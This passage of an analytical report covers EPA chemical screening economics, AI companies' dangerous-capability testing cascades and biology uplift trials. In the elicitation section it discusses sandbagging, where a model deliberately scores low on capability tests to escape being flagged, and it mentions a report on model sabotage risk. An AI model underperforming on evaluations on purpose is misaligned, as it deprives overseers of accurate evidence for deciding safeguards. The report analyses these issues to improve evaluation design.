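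If the regulator knows about a constant bias, it can move the cut-off and recover the full $157 million. The 14 chemicals that EPA used to compare the two methods are enough to detect a constant bias of about a factor of two. They are much less useful for detecting errors that affect only certain kinds of chemical.

Harrill compared safe doses based on short gene-activity studies with EPA's existing values for 20 chemicals. The median difference was a factor of 2.3. In four of the six examples shown, the short study gave a lower safe dose than the existing value, but for dichloroacetic acid it gave one 8.7 times as high. The short study of that chemical used mice, while the existing value came from dogs. When both values came from the same species, the median difference was a factor of 1.5, so some of the disagreement may reflect the choice of animal rather than the length of the study.

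### If the stakes rise

Immediate controls can be a better response to a more dangerous chemical than a more accurate test. When EPA raised the annual cost of each case from $10,000 to $110,000, the value it used for a fatal outcome, both tests had a negative net benefit at medium exposure. Compared with immediate controls, ETAP lost $48 billion and the traditional process lost about $2 trillion.

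Suppose, in the imaginary example, that the regulator can keep controls in place and that a harmful chemical causes losses of $300 million a year instead of $100 million. After a negative short test, the chemical still has a 7 percent chance of being harmful, so the expected loss without controls is $21 million a year. Controls cost $20 million, so the regulator should keep them whatever the short test finds, which makes the test worthless.

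A negative result from the long study lowers the chance of harm to about 2 percent and the expected loss to about $7 million a year, which is low enough to lift the controls. The net benefit is $105 million if controls are in place during the study and −$455 million if they are not. When the health stakes are higher, it is therefore better to impose controls now and use a long study to decide whether to remove them.

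Higher control costs also make accuracy more valuable, because each false positive then costs more. When Hagiwara and colleagues doubled the maximum control cost in their example with a potentially fatal outcome, the slow test went from a net loss to a net gain, although the quick test still had the higher return per dollar.

### Current status of ETAP

EPA released the final case study in mid-2024. Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024) again conclude in *EPA Value of Information Report* that a faster assessment has significant health and economic benefits. EPA's web page *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, last updated in July 2025, still presents ETAP as an approach for chemicals without traditional toxicity data.

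Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that EPA has since issued air pollution standards with an estimate of the cost to industry but not of the health benefits. This change in how EPA treats health benefits does not directly affect ETAP, but a benefit-risk regulator has to put a value on health losses to decide how much a faster or more accurate test is worth.

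## Two-stage testing for dangerous capabilities at AI companies

Leading AI companies test whether new models could help someone cause a disaster, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. They can do much of this testing before release, but long studies quickly go out of date. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, supported an extensive laboratory trial and notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Companies therefore depend heavily on cheap automated tests and use expensive studies sparingly.

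### OpenAI's cascade

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the clearest example of a screening cascade for AI models. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, OpenAI defines a High level of capability, which significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical level, which creates a new kind of risk. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development.

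In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a statement about *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have an AI model, compared with people who do not. The target is thus what people can do, but the first round of tests involves only the model. The process has four steps:

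1. OpenAI decides whether a model needs testing. Every frontier model it plans to release does. A model that OpenAI adapts from one below High normally needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.
2. Every covered model takes a set of *scalable evaluations*, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed in advance that signals that the capability may be present.
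3. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
4. The group decides what to recommend, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

The group can conclude that the model has the capability and recommend safeguards. It can instead conclude that the model lacks it, and if the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action. Or it can ask for a *deep dive*, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, or a study in a biology laboratory.

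The expensive stage is therefore optional whatever the score. Testing may stop after a low score, and after a high score the group can recommend safeguards without a deep dive. OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests work, but it sets no schedule for them. These checks would produce paired measurements.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. It states more explicitly that a low score on some of the automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a capability, it has treated the model as having it.

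The most prominent recent case is Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra meets the threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

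The second stage took less than a month. Cyber tests can be fast because the AI model performs the task itself, whereas a study of biological uplift needs people to spend weeks working in a laboratory.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra.

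### When other rules accept lighter testing

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. An updated model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. The company may use light automated tests to confirm that an update is still below the dangerous level.

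Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds*, which are meant to flag a model early enough that its successors don't reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it still far from dangerous, the company may change the threshold. That can be sensible recalibration, but it could also be a way to explain away an unwelcome result. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

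Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because prespecified tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It can cover smaller improvements in the next Risk Report.

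The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable points, such as after a certain amount of training. If the results are worrying, they have to look more closely. They must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market, although they can reuse earlier work that still applies.

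| Rules | What light testing can settle | What leads to a fuller assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | That a covered model needs no further action | A request from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | That an updated model is still below the dangerous level | A new frontier model, or a material gain in an updated one |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Nothing specified in advance | A regular Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model |
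| EU Code of Practice | Whether to look more closely during development | Placing the model on the market |

The EU Code gives light tests the least influence, because a low score never replaces the full assessment. However, a fuller assessment is not necessarily a definitive study. Google DeepMind's assessments centre on what it calls early warning evaluations, which, as described, don't require a trial with human participants.

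Benchmarks can also affect who tests a model in Europe. Companies that sign the Code normally need independent evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, they can avoid this requirement by showing, partly through comparable benchmark performance, that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

### The gate as a decision

AI companies can use an automated test to choose which models get a definitive study. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The test catches 95 percent of models that have it and clears 60 percent of those that don't. A definitive study costs $2 million and is always correct.

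| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Capability absent | 36% | 54% |

The gate clears 54.5 percent of models, which saves an average of $1.09 million per model. It also misses a dangerous capability in 0.5 percent of all models. If we ignore the cost of the test itself, the gate is better than studying every model only if

0.005 × cost of a miss < $1.09 million

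so a miss has to cost less than about $218 million. Another way to see this is that only one in 109 cleared models has the capability. A company that studied all the cleared models would pay for 109 studies, or $218 million, for each miss it prevented.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Missing a dangerous model would not necessarily lead to such a disaster, but even a one in 900 chance of losing $200 billion is an expected loss of about $220 million. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards raises the chance of such a loss by more than one in 900, the company should study every model.

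Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and the company has an incentive to be optimistic about it, because it pays for the studies while most of the losses from a disaster would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would accept the gate too readily.

The calculation also changes as models improve. If half of new models had the capability, the same test would miss it in 2.5 percent of all models, and the break-even cost of a miss would fall to $26 million. So a gate that made sense for weaker models can become a bad one even if the test remains just as accurate.

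### Why companies set thresholds low

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision and high recall. In the example, recall is 95 percent, but precision, the share of flagged models that have the capability, is only 21 percent, so 79 percent of the definitive studies are on models without it. To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the test would have to clear almost 99 percent of the models without the capability.

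Moving a test's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The next table shows this trade-off, assuming that the scores of models with and without the capability follow two bell curves of equal width. The percentages in the third and fourth columns are shares of all models.

| Capable models caught | Other models cleared | Needless studies | Capable models missed | Break-even cost of a miss |
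|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 24% | 1% | $134 million |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.5% | $218 million |
| 99% | 33% | 60% | 0.1% | $604 million |
| 99.9% | 12% | 80% | 0.01% | $2.1 billion |

The break-even cost compares each gate with studying every model, so it does not show which threshold is best. Lowering the threshold to catch 99 percent of capable models instead of 95 percent adds about $486,000 per model in study costs and prevents misses in 0.4 percent of models. That is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about $122 million. If a miss costs $218 million, the 95 percent gate saves nothing compared with studying every model, while the 99 percent gate saves about $386,000 per model. When misses are very costly, it therefore makes sense to lower the threshold before abandoning the gate.

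The low threshold is expensive. At 99 percent, a company that tests ten models a year would spend $12 million on about six needless studies. If each study took several months, the company would also have to delay releases or go ahead without the results.

A third option is to skip the study and add safeguards to every flagged model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken this precaution when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. With the original 95 percent gate, a flagged model has a 79 percent chance of not needing the safeguards, so the $2 million study is worth running only if unnecessary safeguards would cost more than about $2.5 million.

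Safeguards on a major model can easily cost that much. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. As with the long toxicity study, the best plan may be to impose controls first and use the definitive study to decide whether to remove them.

### When almost every model fails to clear the test

A screening test becomes much less useful once most models score above its threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Those tests could no longer support a strong case that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high either.

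Suppose a test now catches 99 percent of capable models but clears only 5 percent of the others. With the same 10 percent starting chance, it has these effects:

| | Original test | Test that few models clear |
|---|---|---|
| Studies avoided | 54.5% | 4.6% |
| Average saving per model | $1.09 million | $92,000 |
| Capable models missed (share of all models) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Break-even cost of a miss | $218 million | $92 million |
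| Chance of the capability in a flagged model | 21% | 10.4% |
| Chance of the capability in a cleared model | 0.9% | 2.2% |

A flag now barely changes the estimate, since the chance was already 10 percent before the test. The test also wastes money if preparing and running it costs more than $92,000 per model, even if misses do no harm.

This test misses fewer capable models than the original one, but the break-even cost is lower because the test clears so few harmless models that misses make up a larger share of the models it clears. Raising the threshold would help only if capable models still score higher than the others. If most models score close to the maximum, the company needs a harder test or another kind of evidence, which is why Anthropic turned to a laboratory trial.

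Anthropic had a similar problem with tests of whether its models could automate AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Rather than rely only on those judgments, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

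### When a score understates the capability

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Better instructions, more computing time, suitable tools or extra training can all raise its score. If testers do less of this than a determined attacker would, the proxy test systematically underestimates the model's capabilities.

OpenAI tries to limit the bias by testing with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may find better methods after release. Google DeepMind likewise argues that its tests need to be conservative, since other people may put much more effort into elicitation than it does.

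Companies sometimes miss even simple techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low.

A modest bias can more than double the number of capable models that the test misses. If weak elicitation lowered every score by half a standard deviation in the bell-curve example, the test would catch 87 percent of capable models instead of 95 percent, and misses would rise from 0.5 to 1.3 percent of all models. The test would also appear more efficient, because it would avoid 71 percent of studies instead of 54.5 percent.

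If the company knew the size of this bias, it could correct for it by lowering the threshold by the same amount. Deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*, is harder to correct because it may affect only the models that have the capability. If one in five capable models scored low enough to avoid being flagged, and the test caught 95 percent of the rest, it would miss 2.4 percent of all models. Lowering the threshold might not help, because a sandbagging model could score even lower. Repeating the test would not help either, because the error is not random.

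Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. The second response makes models harder to clear, so it leads to more studies or safeguards.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code requires state-of-the-art methods that minimize both weak elicitation and deception by the model. The lighter-touch tests during development are exempt from Appendix 3. This exemption is less dangerous than it would be under OpenAI's system, because a full assessment must still follow before the model reaches the market. Weak elicitation in these tests could still delay the discovery of a dangerous capability.

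### Fast tests and unproven thresholds

OpenAI's main argument for automated gates is that it now releases better models more often, so it needs tests that can keep up. If a company released ten models a year, studying all of them would cost $20 million, while the original gate would reduce this to about $9 million. Automated tests can also run on many versions of a model during training, when a human trial would be impractical. Each version can face the same questions under the same conditions, which makes it easier to compare with earlier models, whereas the results of two human trials may differ simply because they recruited different people.

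Even automated tests take effort, so testing too often can lower the quality of each test. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff needed more time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Another advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company commits to it before seeing the score. Anthropic's more flexible approach lets it use newer and better tests but also gives it more room to interpret an inconvenient result. Commitments can be vague even with fixed thresholds. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure of version 2 but raises moderate concerns about its capability thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. It also objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

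A more basic criticism is that nobody has shown how the indicative thresholds relate to what people can do with a model's help. OpenAI sets the thresholds in advance, but its framework gives no estimate of what share of dangerous models they would catch. The gate's value depends heavily on that share. In the first example, the break-even cost of a miss would be $56 million if the test caught 80 percent of capable models and $1.1 billion if it caught 99 percent.

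Measuring the catch rate directly is almost impossible. To be 95 percent confident that a test catches at least 95 percent of capable models, a company would need to run it on 59 capable models without a miss. If one model in ten has the capability, finding 59 would take about 590 definitive studies and cost about $1.2 billion. Random audits of cleared models, like audits of rejected drug compounds, would find only one miss per 109 studies on average.

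The scores are only part of OpenAI's evidence, since its Safety Advisory Group also considers how reliable the tests are and can ask for a deep dive. That makes the system safer than a purely automatic gate, but experts must use their judgment where the scores haven't been calibrated. A company could learn more from each human study by recording how much the model helped people, instead of only whether it crossed a threshold. Comparing those results with the automated scores, even for a few studies, would help show whether higher scores go with greater uplift.

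## Biology benchmarks compared with laboratory trials of novices

Researchers have tested one generation of AI models in biology with automated benchmarks, with people answering questions at a computer, and with people working in a laboratory, and the results differ widely. In 2025 the best model outscored most virologists on a written test. Novices who used such models about tripled their accuracy on computer-based tasks, but novices who used them in the laboratory were no more likely to complete a full workflow than those who did not.

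### When models overtook the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Each question gives several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one, so guessing rarely works. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except AI models and colleagues, and averaged 22 percent.

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial. He wrote it for METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer use low scores to help rule out danger. A model that troubleshoots better than a virologist might help a novice greatly, but it might hardly help if the novice can't describe the problem, recognize a bad answer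 or carry out a good one.

### Novices answering the questions with a model's help

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices worked either with access to several leading models or with only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the longer coding and problem-solving tasks, each in one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

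Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a factor of about 3.4. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups.

| Task set | Novices with models | Others on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
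| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | Novices with internet only 5%, experts 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | Novices with internet only 10%, experts 31%, models alone 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | Experts 33%, models alone 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | Models alone 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | Best model alone 21% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53% | Novices with internet only 58% |

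On several task sets, the novices did worse than the models they used. On the molecular biology test, they would have nearly doubled their score by submitting the models' answers unchanged. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Two results in the table need some caution. Humanity's Last Exam is the only set on which novices clearly beat the best model, but a few participants found questions from it online, and the researchers stopped collecting its data early. On Long-Form Virology, the researchers gave the novices the scientific paper behind the task, which left less for a model to add.

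The results on written questions come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing or prompting language models. Even so, the study shows that a model's own score can poorly predict how well a novice does with its help, even on written questions, before any laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven of the novices could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that can block biology questions.

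All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence representing the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic code, although the trial used a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three tasks.

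| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture came close (P = 0.059). People with models also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

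Because so few people completed the later tasks, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 percent chance that the effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a registered test would be.

The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of progress within each task, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81 to 96 percent across tasks.

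### What experts had predicted

While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict its results. The table gives the median prediction for the share of people completing the core sequence.

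| Source | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, but they predicted the smallest relative benefit from models, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be luck.

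Learning the results changed the forecasters' views only modestly. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. They expected a larger change if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without, in which case their median estimate would be 0.7 percent.

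### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90 percent chance of finding a significant difference. But only five people in the internet group succeeded, so a significant result would have required at least 13 of the 77 people with models to succeed. That is 17 percent, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

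A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of a significant result:

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with models. The constant 6.2 is for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. With *p*₁ at 6.6 percent, the formula gives these figures:

| True success rate with models | Ratio to internet only | People needed per group |
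|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 1.42 | About 1,200 |
| 13% | 2 | About 250 |
| 20% | 3 | About 80 |

The trial was therefore large enough to detect a tripling of the success rate but could easily have missed a doubling. The researchers calculated that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site would need about 16 times as many people to confirm the pooled estimate of 1.42 on the full sequence.

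The trial was much more sensitive on cell culture, where about half the internet group succeeded. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55 to 74 percent, a factor of only 1.35. But success at one task is itself only a proxy for completing the sequence.

The trial is good evidence that few novices could complete the sequence in eight weeks with mid-2025 models. If 16 percent could, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than 1 percent. But the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

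### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten participants, all staff with no experience of laboratory biology. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet, for a task that takes about three days.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the internet group, but its counts for the two attempts add up to two. Experts helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

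Small trials can easily produce conflicting results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power, because people and tasks vary too much. They would rather record many outcomes and watch closely how people use the model. This is a good way to find where a model helps or misleads people. For example, in an early version of the setup, a model that could handle audio and video repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a company that wants to convert benchmark scores into expected uplift needs a reasonably precise estimate, which ten people can't provide.

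They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because fewer successes with a model are then needed for a significant result. In the Active Site trial, five successes in the model group would have been enough, instead of 13, if nobody in the internet group had completed the core sequence. But the task also has to be feasible with a model, and researchers may not know whether it is until they have run the trial.

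### Why the benchmarks and the trial disagree

One explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill, which text can't easily teach. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

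If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, models could go from good to perfect answers on written benchmarks with little effect on what novices achieve, so the evaluator should spend less on written tests and more on tests that involve physical work. But the cell culture results don't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected that task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone, and the model group had its largest lead on it.

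Novices may also have used the models badly. Some participants barely used them, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. The novices who scored below the models in Zhang and colleagues' study are further evidence for this explanation. However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is too wide to show whether heavier use helped.

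A benchmark may measure a model's ability accurately but not the user's skill with it. People get better at using AI, so the uplift from a model could rise while its benchmark score stays the same. A correction to the score based on trials of novices in 2025 would then underestimate the risk from more practiced users. It could also be wrong for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

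The most recent evidence supports a third explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis focused on the molecular cloning task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

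The original analysis suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, but it may have understated how often people succeeded at the hands-on part. It found that 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials and that only 12 of those 56, or 21 percent, completed the task. However, many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

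Better advice could have raised the model group's completion rate to roughly 32 percent at most. Sixty people in that group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people would have completed the task. The actual completion rates were 16 percent with models and 18 percent without. The true effect of better advice would probably be smaller than this limit suggests, because people who spotted the right choice may also have been better at the laboratory work.

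If bad advice was the main problem, an improved written test could have predicted much of the trial's result. Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included cloning problems, yet those models often failed when novices asked for help with a real cloning problem. Benchmark questions are usually clear and complete, while novices leave out important details. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle poor questions much better. The trial's result may therefore be a poor guide to the uplift from current models.

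The three explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance may vary by task. For mid-2025 models, bad advice seems to have mattered a great deal in molecular cloning, but the reanalysis doesn't show how much it mattered in the other tasks.

Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble real laboratory decisions more closely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from real laboratory records. The AI model sees the evidence available at the time and has to choose the next step. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, so the test can still measure progress. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge they needed but did not use it unprompted, and a novice would not know which hint to give.

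OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another such test, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Both tests could reveal bad advice, but neither measures how well a person can carry out good advice.

### The cost per model

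The difference in total cost between laboratory trials and benchmarks can be small, despite trials' reputation for being far more expensive. Righetti puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million to build, and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million.

Reusing a benchmark lowers its cost per model only while its scores remain informative. Four frontier models came out while the trial ran, or about two a month. The table is based on the assumptions that this rate continues and that each test run costs $2,200, as one run of Humanity's Last Exam did.

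| Useful life of the benchmark | Models tested | Cost per model at $0.4 million | Cost per model at $2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | $102,000 | $727,000 |
| 6 months | 12 | $36,000 | $244,000 |
| 24 months | 48 | $11,000 | $63,000 |

If both benchmarks last six months, the ratio *w* of a benchmark's cost to that of a $1.9 million trial of a single model is about 0.02 for the cheaper benchmark and 0.13 for the more expensive one. The one-step rule says ρ² should exceed *w*, so the correlation ρ with laboratory uplift should be above 0.14 for the cheaper benchmark and 0.36 for the more expensive one. Nobody knows the correlation across models, because the Active Site trial gives only one data point.

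How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its purpose. Righetti notes that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, after which the benchmarks can no longer be used to rule out danger. The Virology Capabilities Test could never be used that way for the leading models, because one of them already outscored 94 percent of experts in the paper that introduced the test. The test can still measure progress, since the highest possible score is far above the experts' 22 percent.

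A trial can also cover several models at once. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants access to another model is easy. If four models share a trial, the cost is $475,000 per model. But if participants can switch freely between models, the trial measures only the combined effect. A reassuring result would be some evidence about all four, but a worrying one would not show which model was responsible. To measure the models individually, researchers would need a separate group of participants for each.

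### Repeating the trial to recalibrate the benchmarks

Righetti thinks running a laboratory trial for every new model would be impractical, because a trial takes weeks and a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. Righetti instead proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, alongside the benchmarks that companies run on each model. Each trial would show how well current benchmark scores predict what people can do.

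At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, and a separate trial for each of 24 new models would cost about $46 million. Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since four people spent more than a year on the first trial. They could probably prepare a repeat faster, but running a new trial every six months might still require more than one team.

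Two trials would also give only a rough estimate of how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and more if success becomes common. Uplift would have to grow by about 12 points between trials for the change to be clearly distinguishable from noise. If the tasks stay the same, the researchers could combine the internet-only groups from both trials, which would lower the required growth to about 10 points.

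Whether that is good enough depends on how fast uplift grows. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected success with models to reach 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. A trial of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the 2030 figure as an improvement over the internet. But the forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how much the models' advice had improved. A repeat would have about an 85 percent chance of detecting an uplift of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a larger effect.

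Trials can also become harder to repeat, as they have in software. In early 2025, METR's randomized trial of 16 experienced open-source developers found that tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although the developers had expected to save time and coding benchmarks suggested that models could do much of a programmer's work. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18 percent for ten of the original developers and by 4 percent for 47 new ones, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks. By July 2026 Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal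 view, estimated that coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives everyone a model, so nobody has to work without AI. People with the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

Biologists could use the same design if they can no longer recruit people willing to work without AI. It would show how much better a new model is than an old one, but they would still need the earlier trial to estimate the total uplift. Between trials, they could give new models the questions that novices asked in 2025 and check whether the advice has improved. This would cost far less than a new trial, but it would not show whether people could follow the better advice successfully.

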